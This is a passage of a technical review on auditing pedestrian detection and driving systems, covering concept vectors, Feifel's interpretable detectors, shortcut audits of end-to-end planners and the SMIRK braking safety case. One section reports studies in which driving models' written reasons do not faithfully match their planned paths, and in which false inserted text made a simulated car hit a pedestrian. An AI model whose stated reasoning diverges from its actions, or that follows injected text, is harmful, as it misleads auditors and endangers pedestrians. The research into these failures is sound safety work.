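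General-purpose models had similar problems. CLIP, the model that Gannamaneni and colleagues used to label pedestrians, matched pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. The accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when researchers put the logo on every image. In photographs of people holding fish, CLIP responded to the people, particularly their faces, rather than the fish.

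If a backbone responds mainly to faces, a pedestrian detector built on it could do worse with people walking away from the car. Kauffmann and colleagues did not test this, and further training on road images might correct it. An auditor could check by comparing miss rates for people facing towards and away from the camera, at equal size and visibility.

A shared backbone also creates a problem for safety cases that rely on redundancy. Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of pedestrians. If their errors are independent, both miss the same person only 0.25% of the time. That rises to 5% if an inherited shortcut causes all their errors. A developer who counts the second detector as a backup should therefore measure how often both miss the same people, even if the detectors were trained on different road images.

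## Detectors built to reason from body parts

Researchers can also build concept vectors into a detector during training, instead of looking for them afterwards. A network trained to organise its activations around heads and legs may rely more on meaningful features, and an auditor may find it easier to check. Feifel (2025) tested this idea in his University of Oldenburg doctoral thesis, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, which builds on papers he wrote with colleagues from the carmaker Stellantis and other institutions.

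One of his detectors learns prototypes, vectors that stand for typical pedestrians. Another learns a vector for each of four labelled body parts. He then adapted the body-part detector from synthetic images to real photographs without labels for the real training images.

### The baseline detectors

Feifel's baseline divides the image into cells of 4 by 4 pixels and, instead of using template boxes, predicts how likely each cell is to be the centre of a pedestrian. It also predicts the height and width of the box and a small correction to the centre's position, because the true centre rarely falls exactly on the grid. Training penalises a wrong score just beside the true centre less than one far away, because nobody can say exactly which pixel is the centre.

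The baseline is strong, so any advantage of the new designs doesn't come from comparing them with an outdated detector. With a backbone called HRNet, the baseline's averaged miss rate on the reasonable subset of CityPersons was 8.8%, against 8.7% for the best published detector in the thesis's comparison.

A second baseline also labels the pixels that show a head, torso, arm or leg. It deletes any box that contains no body-part pixels. This baseline has no concept vectors, so comparing it with the body-part detector helps isolate what the vectors add.

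### The filtered miss rate

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, by Feifel et al., argues that the reasonable subset is a poor guide to safety because it contains mostly small, distant people and can leave out somebody standing directly in front of the car. The paper therefore proposes a filtered miss rate, which covers only clearly visible pedestrians within a certain range.

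It averages the miss rate $m_i$ for this group over nine confidence thresholds, which depend on the number of false positives per image as in the ordinary benchmark:

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9}\ln m_i\right).$$

This is a geometric mean. A stricter version counts only ghost detections, which are false positives with no pedestrian nearby. A box drawn too large around a real person doesn't count. The thresholds can therefore be lower, and the miss rate usually falls.

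The filter can change which detector looks best. When the team trained each network 11 times, FPN-ResNet-50 did worse on average than MDLA on the reasonable subset (11.6% against 10.5%). For clearly visible people nearby, FPN-ResNet-50 averaged 4.5% and MDLA 4.7%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

The thesis reports separate results for people up to 24 metres away and people 24 to 48 metres away. Feifel presents these limits as the distances a car needs to stop from 30 and 50 km/h, but the braking parameters he prints give about 22 and 45 metres. Those parameters include 0.4 seconds of processing time, 6 metres of fixed allowances and a friction coefficient of 0.3, which corresponds to a slippery road.

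More seriously, the limits give credit for detections that come too late. On the thesis's assumptions, a car travelling at 30 km/h can't stop for someone inside the nearer zone, so a detector that first finds a pedestrian at 15 metres is credited with a detection although the car will still hit them. At 50 km/h, the car can't stop for anyone in either zone, and the filtered miss rate leaves out the people beyond 48 metres for whom braking would still work. On a dry road, with a friction coefficient of 0.8, the formula gives a stopping distance of 25 metres at 50 km/h, so the farther zone becomes the useful one.

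The thesis also defines "clearly visible" loosely. It excludes a person only if other objects or people cover more than half of the relevant area in the box, so someone with 45% of their body behind a parked car can still count.

### Comparing image regions with a vector

Both new designs use the same calculation. The network turns each region of the image into a vector $z$, as an ordinary detector does, and then measures its squared distance from a learned vector $x$:

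$$\Delta = \sum_k (z_k - x_k)^2.$$

A small distance means that the region resembles whatever $x$ represents. The network converts the distance into a probability,

$$p = \sigma\left(\beta\,\frac{\mu - \Delta}{s} + \eta\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances, $\beta$ and $\eta$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in Schwalbe's concept models.

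Suppose the vector for "leg" is $(0.9, 0.2, 0.4)$, with $\mu = 0.6$, $s = 0.2$, $\beta = 2$ and $\eta = -1$. A region with $z = (0.8, 0.3, 0.5)$ has a distance of 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03 and a probability of 99%. A patch of road with $z = (0.2, 0.7, 0.5)$ has a distance of 0.75 and a probability of 8%. The probability is 50% at a distance of 0.5, which Feifel calls the critical distance.

Two extra penalties during training produce this arrangement. The clustering penalty is the average squared distance between leg regions and the leg vector, so reducing it brings those regions closer to the vector. The separation penalty pushes other regions away, mainly those near or inside the critical distance. In the example, the patch of road at 0.75 would add only 0.006 to this penalty before weighting. A patch at 0.5 would add 1, and one at 0.3, which the network would wrongly label as a leg, would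 add 57. Beyond three times the critical distance, the penalty's effect is negligible.

Training changes the vectors and the rest of the network together, whereas in Schwalbe's work on already trained detectors, the concept model could use only what the network had already learned. Building the vectors in should therefore produce cleaner groups. Most of the network remains as opaque as before, though, because the distance explains only the last step and not how dozens of earlier layers compute $z$.

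### Prototypes that nobody can name

The prototype detector learns four vectors, called prototypes, for the centre of a pedestrian. It combines the similarities to these prototypes into a single centre score, which replaces the baseline's score. The training labels don't specify what each prototype should represent. A further penalty discourages the network from using the same prototype for every pedestrian.

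The table shows filtered miss rates on the 500 validation images of Cityscapes, the collection of street photographs that CityPersons is based on. All three detectors use MDLA.

| Detector | Up to 24 m | 24 to 48 m | Up to 24 m, ghosts only | 24 to 48 m, ghosts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.18% | 5.07% | 1.16% | 3.07% |
| Baseline with body-part labels | 3.03% | 5.70% | 0.24% | 3.58% |
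| Prototype detector | 0.92% | 6.89% | 0.16% | 3.66% |

The prototype detector did better than the plain baseline nearby and worse farther away. Its lead in the ghosts-only column is not enough to show that it misses one-seventh as many people, because there are only 416 clearly visible pedestrians within 24 metres. Missing one of them gives a miss rate of 0.24%, so an average of 0.16% is possible only if the detector missed nobody at one or more thresholds.

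A single threshold with no misses can sharply lower a geometric mean. The logarithm of zero doesn't exist, so evaluation software has to substitute a tiny number, such as $10^{-10}$. With that substitute, a detector that misses 1% of people at eight thresholds and nobody at the ninth has an average miss rate of 0.13% instead of about 1%, even though it may have missed only four more people at each of the other thresholds. Safety engineers would learn more from the number of people missed at the threshold the car will use.

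The thesis also reports only one trained network per design, and Feifel chose the best version of each by its score on the same validation images, which inflates the scores of every detector in the table. In the earlier experiment with 11 runs, the confidence interval for MDLA implies that single runs typically differed from the average by about 0.7 points, so the lead of 1.26 points in the first column could be partly luck.

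The prototype approach was based on ProtoPNet, a 2019 network that classified birds by comparing parts of a photograph with learned examples. To find out what the four pedestrian prototypes represented, Feifel looked at the five pedestrians closest to each one. He found it hard to tell what distinguished the four groups, and notes that this agrees with other research on how well people can interpret prototypes. This is a serious criticism of the approach, because saying that a pedestrian resembles prototype 3 explains little if nobody can say what prototype 3 is.

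The plots in the thesis show a clear separation between pedestrian centres and background, but both lie at distances of roughly 2.42 to 2.44 from the prototypes, so a pedestrian is only about 1% closer than a piece of road. The network can turn this small difference into a reliable score, but it is misleading to say that the pedestrian closely resembles the prototype.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes a broader argument for such networks. She argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She also disputes the assumption, which the US defence research agency DARPA made in its programme on explainable AI, that interpretable models are less accurate. Feifel's new designs didn't perform clearly worse overall, which gives her some support on accuracy. His results don't address the complaint that the prototypes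 lack a recognisable meaning, and he responded to that by deciding the meanings in advance.

### Vectors for the head, torso, arm and leg

The concept detector learns one vector for each of these four parts, using pixel labels. Most experiments used *SynPeDS*, the synthetic dataset from the KI Absicherung project, because its labels are richer. Feifel trained on 9,885 of its images and validated on 696, which show 2,083 clearly visible people within 24 metres.

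With MDLA, the concept detector's filtered miss rate for these people was 3.45%, compared with 3.76% for the baseline with body-part labels. The concept detector was better on all four detection metrics with MDLA but slightly worse on three of them with HRNet, so the thesis's claim of better results on all four is true only for MDLA.

At fixed settings, the two detectors differed by about four missed pedestrians. With an average of 0.1 ghosts per image, the concept detector missed 2.06% of nearby pedestrians (about 43 people) and the baseline missed 2.26% (about 47). With one false positive of any kind per image, the concept detector missed about 40 and the baseline about 36. These results suggest that concept vectors did not noticeably help or harm detection on familiar synthetic images, so a developer could add them without losing much accuracy.

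### What the assurance metrics measure

Feifel argues that a safety case needs evidence about the network's internal properties as well as its miss rate. He calls measures of these properties assurance metrics. One is the IoU between predicted and labelled body parts. On nearby pedestrians in *SynPeDS*, this IoU was 91% for the concept detector and 90% for the baseline with body-part labels.

The more original metric measures how cleanly the internal activations separate a body part from the background:

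$$CQ = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

In the strict version, 99% of the real leg regions lie within distance $a$ of the leg vector, and 99% of background regions lie farther than $b$ from it. If $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.8, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 would mean perfect separation, and a negative score means the two groups overlap.

Averaged over the four body parts, the strict score was 0.91 for the concept detector and −0.19 for the baseline. A version that uses median distances gave 0.85 and 0.52. These figures need checking, because under the printed definition the strict score can't exceed the median score, yet it does for the concept detector. The plotted distances still support the main finding, with body parts and background overlapping heavily in the baseline and hardly at all in the concept detector.

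It is less clear what this finding shows. The concept detector had been trained to minimise and maximise exactly these distances. The baseline had no such vectors, so Feifel had to construct them by averaging its activations for each body part. The comparison therefore shows that the extra penalties worked as intended, but not that the baseline had learned less about legs. The baseline labelled legs almost as accurately as the concept detector did.

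A statistical test in the thesis adds little evidence. Correctly recognised body parts were significantly closer to their vectors than randomly chosen background was. But the network recognises a body part only if it is close to its vector, so testing only correctly recognised parts almost guarantees this result.

Feifel also altered the images and measured the separation again. Changing the brightness or saturation made no difference, and changing the contrast made little. Changing the hue lowered the strict score by 0.11, which suggests that the vectors partly encode colour. The separation score does not measure how many people the detector would miss, so an auditor should also test the detector on pedestrians in unusually coloured clothes and count the missed detections.

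### From synthetic images to real streets

Checking whether the leg vector also works on real photographs is a stronger test, because a vector that represented some peculiarity of the rendering software should work badly on real legs. Feifel, Bonarens and Köster argue in *Domain Adaptive Pedestrian Detection Based on Semantic Concepts* that learning body parts from synthetic images improves detection in real ones, and the thesis develops their method.

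The detector first trains on labelled synthetic images. A frozen copy then labels real photographs, and a second copy trains on these automatic labels and the original synthetic data. The method accepts a box as a pedestrian if its centre score is above 0.6 and ignores boxes scoring between 0.1 and 0.6 as too uncertain. The final detector uses a running average of the second copy's weights, which makes training more stable.

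All the results below come from real Cityscapes images. The miss rates count all false positives.

| Detector and training | Missed up to 24 m | Missed at 24 to 48 m | Body-part IoU up to 24 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with body-part labels, synthetic only | 19.8% | 25.8% | 48% |
| Concept detector, synthetic only | 17.4% | 25.7% | 60% |
| Concept detector, adapted to real images | 8.3% | 14.8% | 67% |
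| Baseline with body-part labels, real labelled images | 3.0% | 5.7% | 75% |

Before adaptation, the concept detector labelled real body parts much better than the baseline did. This is the best evidence in the thesis that the vectors capture something about people that carries over to new images. The effect on detection was much smaller, at 2.4 points for nearby pedestrians and almost zero for those farther away.

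Adaptation then more than halved the miss rate for nearby people. The concept vectors may not be the reason, because the thesis doesn't report what the same self-training would have done for the baseline, which might have improved just as much. Even after adaptation, the concept detector missed nearly three times as many nearby people as the baseline trained on real labels.

Self-training can also preserve a shortcut. If the frozen copy gives a person in unusual clothes a score below 0.1, the method treats that person as background, and the second copy learns to ignore people like them. An auditor should therefore check whether adaptation reduced the miss rate for each group the original detector had trouble with.

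### Whether a leg vector explains a detection

If the concept detector draws a box around a man and correctly labels the pixels of his legs, this does not show that it recognised him by his legs. The boxes come from a parallel branch, which predicts centres and sizes from the same activations without using the concept vectors. Similarity to the leg vector explains why the network labelled some pixels as a leg, but the box may have a different cause.

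The software combines the two branches' outputs only at the end, when it deletes boxes that contain no body part. Finding a leg can prevent a box from being deleted but can't create one, so if the centre branch misses a woman, the detector doesn't report her even if the other branch has labelled her legs perfectly. Feifel acknowledges that no part of the network assembles body parts into a person, and suggests adding this step in future work.

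The prototype detector has the opposite weakness. Its prototypes determine the centre score but have no clear meaning. Someone auditing the features would want detections that follow from evidence people can name, and neither design provides them yet.

Training both branches on shared activations may still encourage the centre branch to use body parts. To test this, an auditor could overwrite the shared activations at the legs with activations from nearby road, then run the centre branch again. As a control, the auditor could overwrite the same number of cells beside the person. If overwriting the legs lowers the centre score much more than the control does, the legs matter to the detection. Running the same test on the baseline would show whether the concept vectors had made any difference.

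Like a concept vector found after training, the leg vector could also encode an artefact, because the clustering penalty favours any feature that leg regions share. If activations had only two numbers, one for leg shape and one for nearby paving stones, and nearly all the legs in training stood on paving, the leg vector might settle at $(0.9, 0.9)$. A leg on grass, at $(0.9, 0.1)$, would then have a distance of 0.64, so with a critical distance of 0.5 the network wouldn't recognise it as a leg. The separation score would still be excellent on test images full of paving.

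The method does offer some protection, because street images contain a lot of paving without legs and the separation penalty pushes those regions away, so paving alone can't pass for a leg. In the example, paving without a leg, at $(0.1, 0.9)$, also has a distance of 0.64. But this prevents only false alarms. The network may still recognise a leg only when there is paving, and so miss a person on a grass verge. This concern is realistic because Dreyer and colleagues found that background features contributed to detections in ordinary networks. Pasting the same people onto paving, grass and bare road would reveal the problem, and the auditor should record body-part labels and boxes separately.

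Another option is to leave the detector unchanged and check its output with a separate model. *Interpretable Model Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (Keser, 2023) describes a system that cuts out each detected object, looks for parts such as arms and legs, and classifies the object from those parts. The system works with any detector and raises an alarm if its classification disagrees with the detector's. Because it examines only detected objects, it can't find a pedestrian the detector missed.

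### The safety argument and its gaps

Feifel sets out an initial safety argument in goal structuring notation. Its top claim is that pedestrian detection with a deep neural network is acceptably safe to operate.

| Supporting claim | Strategy | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of missing clearly visible people nearby is under control | Concentrate on the pedestrians who matter most for safety | Filtered miss rates |
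| The network's lack of interpretability is under control | Build in prototypes or body-part vectors | Body-part IoU and separation scores |
| The detector generalises from synthetic to real images | Adapt it with unlabelled photographs | The same metrics on real images |

Feifel also identifies branches of the argument for robustness, uncertainty and the remaining detection errors, but he doesn't develop them, which leaves large gaps. In his opening example, an ordinary detector misses a pedestrian directly in front of the car after he adds speckled noise to the image. The adapted concept detector still finds this pedestrian, but one image isn't enough to establish robustness. Without a measure of uncertainty, the car also has no way to detect when conditions make the detector unreliable.

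The first row is the most useful because it directly concerns people the car might hit. It still needs a maximum acceptable miss rate and a reason for it. The team's 2022 paper, *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, suggests choosing a confidence threshold at which the detector misses nobody nearby in the validation data. That data contained 348 nearby people, as the paper defines them. Even if the detector found them all, its true miss rate could be as high as 0.9% at 95% confidence, assuming that new roads resemble those in the data.

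The middle row is missing a step, because separation scores don't show that the detections depend on the body-part groups. Until someone demonstrates this dependence, a high score should not count as evidence that the detector has no shortcuts.

*Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks* (Feifel, Bonarens and Köster, 2021) gives another reason to want such designs. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, calls for engineers to break a system into parts and trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. Engineers can't trace requirements to millions of unexplained weights, but they can trace them to the prototypes and the penalties that shape them, which makes the design easier to review. However, one requirement in the paper's scheme is that the network should learn features that distinguish pedestrian centres, and the code can encourage this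 but not guarantee it. Engineers still have to test whether the trained network has learned such features, including on people and places missing from its training images.

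## Auditing driving systems that plan directly from sensor data

In a conventional system, separate software plans the car's path from the pedestrian detector's boxes. An end-to-end planner is a neural network that turns camera images and the car's own motion directly into a path, usually a list of points to reach over the next few seconds. According to *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026), the industry is moving towards such systems. An auditor of an end-to-end planner has to find out which objects change the path, because the network may never produce a pedestrian box, or may produce a correct one that has no effect on the path.

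### From images to a planned path

SparseDrive, a planner with published weights, converts six images from cameras around the car into queries, which are lists of numbers that each represent one road user or map element. Each query comes with a position, speed, category and confidence score. The last part of the network, the planning head, uses the 50 road users with the highest confidence to choose six points for the car to drive through.

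Developers train these planners by imitation, adjusting the network until its paths resemble those of human drivers in recordings. The recordings show that a driver slowed down but not why. If drivers often braked near a certain building because people cross the road there, the planner can learn to brake for the building.

The usual test measures the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path. Earlier research found that on nuScenes, a collection of recordings from Boston and Singapore, this distance hardly changes when the planner is given no information about the car's surroundings. The car's current motion already predicts most of what it will do next. A good score is therefore little evidence that a planner responds to pedestrians.

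### Three signals for each object

*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit that works on a finished planner without retraining it. The audit combines three signals for each object the planner has detected.

- **Influence ($I$):** the auditor removes the object's query, runs the planning head again and measures how far the path moves. Dividing by the largest change that any object in the frame causes gives a value from 0 to 1.
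- **Physical relevance ($\rho$):** a formula estimates from the object's position, speed and category whether it could affect the car at all.
- **Variation across environments ($\sigma$):** the auditor compares the influence in, for example, sun, rain and darkness. A large variation suggests a shortcut that works only in some conditions.

Physical relevance is

$$\rho = c \cdot \max(\pi, \tau) \cdot \omega,$$

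where $c$ is the detection confidence and $\pi$ measures how far the object, or its predicted movement, overlaps the car's corridor. The urgency $\tau$ rises towards 1 as a collision gets closer, and $\omega$ gives extra weight to pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. The final score is

$$I\,(1-\rho)\,(1+\lambda\sigma),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the third signal. The audit flags an object as a likely shortcut if its score is above 0.5, but never if its physical relevance is 0.6 or more.

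### A test with planted shortcuts

Nobody knows which objects a real planner wrongly relies on, so Guo and colleagues generated 400 artificial scenes and used a planner made of hand-written rules. The scenes contain lists of objects rather than images. The planner brakes for vehicles and pedestrians on a collision course, but it also has two planted shortcuts, braking for mailboxes everywhere and for billboards only in sunshine.

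| Object | Number | Average influence | Average physical relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in or entering the car's path | 402 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Pedestrian | 153 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Tree | 851 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mailbox | 204 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Billboard | 171 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Mailboxes influence the plan slightly more than pedestrians do, so influence alone can't identify the shortcut. The combined score separates the two. Without the third signal, an average mailbox scores 0.84 × 0.94 = 0.79, while the average pedestrian is too physically relevant to flag.

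The researchers repeated the test five times, each time with about 1,790 objects, of which the planner wrongly relied on about 265. In the results below, precision is the share of flagged objects that were real shortcuts, recall is the share of shortcuts that the method flagged, and F1 combines the two. The last column shows the results with large random errors added to the objects' positions, speeds and confidence scores.

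| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence only | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Physical relevance only | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Variation across environments only | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Combined score | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Influence alone flagged about 700 objects, around 470 of them wrongly. Most of these mistakes were road users for whom the planner was right to brake. Physical relevance alone flagged hundreds of trees that the planner ignored. Comparing environments missed the mailboxes, because that shortcut worked in every environment. It also wrongly flagged pedestrians, because the planner correctly drove more cautiously around them at night.

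The combined score's good result came only from influence and physical relevance. Measuring variation, the third signal, requires several estimates for the same object in different environments, which an audit of single frames doesn't provide. In a separate test with 2,000 artificial objects, adding variation raised recall from 0.51 to 0.83. But the researchers had assigned the signal values themselves, so this shows only that the formula works when such a signal is available.

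The main test also favoured the method, because the planted shortcuts were stationary objects, nearly all beside the road, and the physical formula gives such objects a low score. A planner that yields only to pedestrians in dark clothes also relies on a shortcut, but the method would have no separate object to flag.

Guo and colleagues then tested whether hiding the flagged objects made the planner more stable. They first deleted every physically irrelevant object and measured how far the plan moved. A crude repair that had already hidden all those objects got a perfect score because there was nothing left to delete, so they inserted a new irrelevant object instead. On this second measure, where 1 means that the plan does not move, hiding the objects flagged by the combined score raised stability from 0.82 to 0.97. The crude repair reached 0.99, but it hid 67% of all objects, compared with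 13% for the combined score.

### The audit of SparseDrive

SparseDrive is the only real planner that Guo and colleagues audited. They used 81 nuScenes frames with 4,016 detected road users. Removing a physically relevant road user changed the planned path by 4.6% on average, compared with 0.5% for an irrelevant one. The planner therefore responds mostly to relevant road users, although the paper's breakdown includes only 64 of them.

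The most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the path by 4.8% on average, which the researchers describe as occasionally severe reliance on shortcuts. But they compare the highest of about 40 values per frame with an average, and the highest of many values can be large by chance. A fairer comparison would be with the most influential relevant road user in the same frame. The scaling of influence causes a similar problem, because on a nearly empty road some object always gets an influence of 1, even if removing it moves the path by only a few centimetres.

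Hiding the flagged objects increased the average distance between the planner's path and the human driver's from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. Guo and colleagues conclude that this standard measure does not detect a change in what a planner relies on. The planner may also have had good reason to use some of those objects, but real frames have no labels that could settle this.

### How far the audit covers pedestrians

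All 153 pedestrians in the artificial scenes were relevant by design, and the paper gives no separate results for pedestrians in real images. The paper is therefore not evidence that SparseDrive yields to people.

The score also can't reveal a pedestrian whom the planner ignores, because an influence of zero gives a score of zero. An auditor could instead use the same measurements to list people with high physical relevance and low influence. Even that list would leave out anyone the planner failed to detect, since they have no query to remove.

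The physical formula is risky for people beside the road. A child standing still 4 metres to the side of the car's path would get a relevance of zero, and multiplying by the extra weight for pedestrians would leave it at zero. If the planner slows down for the child, the audit may flag this caution as a shortcut, and the repair would then hide the child from the planning head. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses a category that would prevent this. It classes a pedestrian beside a crossing as "dormant" if they do not affect the car now but could within half a second by stepping out.

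Multiplying by confidence can also make the audit flag a real hazard as a shortcut. If the planner detects a person directly ahead at night with a confidence of 0.3, their relevance is at most 0.3 before the extra weight. If that person is also the most influential object in the frame, the score could reach 0.7, which is high enough to be flagged.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, erased a pedestrian from each of 246 real scenes and compared the plans that six driving models made with and without the person. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian would have come within 1 metre of them. In only 15 of these cases (1.9%), showing the model the pedestrian both moved the plan by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance.

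The car had been stationary in most of the recordings, so the researchers told the models that it was travelling at 4 or 8 metres per second. This may have conflicted with the images, but the result was similar at the recorded speeds, with one successful response in 53 cases.

In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) inserted pedestrians and cars into the paths of six driving models. An ordinary detector found the inserted objects in 99.3% of the front-camera images, so poor visibility probably doesn't explain the failures. The best result for a standing pedestrian came from Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 with the person two seconds ahead, and 62% of its plans were still unsafe. Alpamayo generally identified the inserted pedestrians in its written reasoning, but its planned path mostly failed to avoid them.

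### When a model gives its reasons in words

Alpamayo is a vision-language-action model, which generates text about the scene as well as a path. A typical sentence might be "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk." Like a heat map, this text may not faithfully explain the model's output, even though it looks like the answer an auditor wants. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, notes that some models produce the text and the path from the same visual features, without the path depending on the text.

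A model's explanation and its planned path can change together without one causing the other. *Lost in Fog* (2026) disturbed the input images of an earlier model, Alpamayo R1. The path moved by 21.8 metres on average when the explanation changed and by 4.1 metres when it stayed the same, but a severe disturbance could easily have changed both.

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the text and kept the images fixed. They tested Alpamayo and another model, ORION, in the CARLA simulator. As a control, they put each model's own text back in the same way, which left the planned path unchanged.

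The meaning of text given to Alpamayo 1.5 clearly affected its driving. On an empty road, a false written reason to brake for a pedestrian shortened the model's planned travel over two seconds by an average of 0.35 metres. When the model drove continuously with this text, it had covered 14.9 metres less than normal after 5.9 seconds (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 21.9 metres).

ORION gave a very different result. Inserting text that had accompanied braking shortened its planned travel by 0.44 metres on average, but the same words in random order shortened it by almost as much (0.43 metres), and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect. Yet ORION's stated intention matched its driving more often than Alpamayo's did (92% versus 47% for Alpamayo 1.5 near a crossing pedestrian). An auditor who checked only this match would have trusted the wrong model's explanations.

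A path that depends on the text can also be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb and gave Alpamayo 1.5 false text stating that the road was clear. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in all four runs, but it always stopped without the false text. With the pedestrian in the middle of the lane, it crashed in three of four runs. The false text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane. Alpamayo learned from real images, so it may depend more on text in a simulator than it would on a road.

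Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, made similar changes using real recordings. Rewriting Alpamayo 1.5's stated decision moved its path by 0.64 metres more than a harmless rewording did. Blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres. The text's modest effect limits what it can explain, but is not necessarily bad for safety, since a car should yield to a visible pedestrian regardless of the text.

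The same study found that Alpamayo 1.5 went in its stated direction, left or right, in only 71 of 155 scenes. This figure may be too low, because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by which side the path ended on. A small move to the left on a road that bends right could therefore count as a contradiction.

Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by having people judge the paths in context. They examined 150 explanations from Alpamayo 1.5, each paired with a path, and first checked whether each explanation fitted the scene, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense. One hundred explanations passed, including only three of the eight about yielding, though eight are too few for a reliable rate.

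Among the 100 sound explanations, 26 came with a path that did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning sign, and the researchers propose checking for it while the car is driving. In a safety case, this check could support a claim that the car detects some of its own planning errors. To claim that the car yields because of the pedestrian, a developer would still have to show that removing the pedestrian from the images changes the path.

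## A safety case for pedestrian emergency braking: SMIRK

A Swedish research project has published a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, along with the software and data. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe the safety case as the first of its kind, as far as they know. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and the team warns against ever using it in a real vehicle. Because the test results are public, outsiders can check whether they support the team's claims and see where a feature audit would have helped.

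### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK uses a radar and one forward-facing camera.

1. The radar tracks objects ahead and calculates the time to collision. Below four seconds, SMIRK examines the latest camera image. At the top speed of 70 km/h, four seconds is about 78 metres.
2. A small pedestrian detector, YOLOv5s, looks for a person in the image.
3. If it finds one, a second network, an autoencoder, checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training data.
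4. A few fixed rules check plausibility, for example that pedestrians do not fly.
5. If every check succeeds, the car brakes at full power.

An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, here 1,024, and then tries to rebuild the image from them. Since it has practised only on the training images, it should rebuild familiar objects well and strange ones badly. The reconstruction error is

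$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

where $x_i$ is a value in the original image, $x'_i$ the rebuilt value and $n$ the number of values. SMIRK rejects an object if $E$ exceeds 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this corresponds to a typical error of about 6% of the range.

The team first gave the autoencoder the whole image, but a strange object changed the error too little to stand out from the background. It now receives only the contents of the detector's box, stretched to the usual proportions of a pedestrian. The autoencoder is unreliable at close range, so SMIRK uses it only for objects at least 10 metres away. Once the autoencoder rejects an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the encounter.

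The team chose very narrow operating conditions so that it could finish a full safety case. The car drives on a single-lane rural road through open green fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The team followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine-learning components. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each producing evidence and one part of the safety argument.

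**Stage 1, scoping,** defines what the component must do for the vehicle to be safe. SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for a ghost object. It rated a miss as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake after a miss but can do nothing about sudden, needless braking.

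**Stage 2, requirements,** turns these hazards into measurable limits, such as a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres. SMIRK must also recognise upright pedestrians whatever their pose, size or appearance, but this requirement has no separate limit. Hawkins and colleagues want system requirements to state how much risk is acceptable, but SMIRK's minimum detection rate of 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and the team checked mainly that the system could achieve it. The limit is therefore weak evidence of what would be safe enough.

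**Stage 3, data,** covers whether the images are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. The team simulated eight human figures in 616 scenarios each and five basic shapes in 20 scenarios each, then divided the data into three sets.

| Data set | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
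| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

Using different figures for training and final testing is good practice, because the detector can't pass the test by recognising a figure it saw in training. But it weakens the team's argument about balance. The eight figures together roughly match the mix of men, women and children in fatal Swedish pedestrian accidents, with extra women for fairness, but the detector was trained on only two men, one woman and no children.

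**Stage 4, learning,** documents how the developers trained and selected the model. They trained the detector from scratch and set its confidence threshold at 0.448 to limit false positives. On the internal test data, the detector still produced false positives in 0.42% of images within 80 metres, mostly by mistaking cones and spheres for people. SMIRK met the 0.1% limit only with the autoencoder, which cut the rate to 0.012%.

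**Stage 5, verification,** tests the finished model on data not used in its development. Engineers who had not helped develop the model led this work.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss rate within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
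| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first two rows seem inconsistent because the team divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian. In images with a pedestrian, the detector alone found 99.9% of pedestrians within 80 metres. Most of the false positives left after the autoencoder were real children far away whose bounding boxes fitted badly, so braking for them would have been right.

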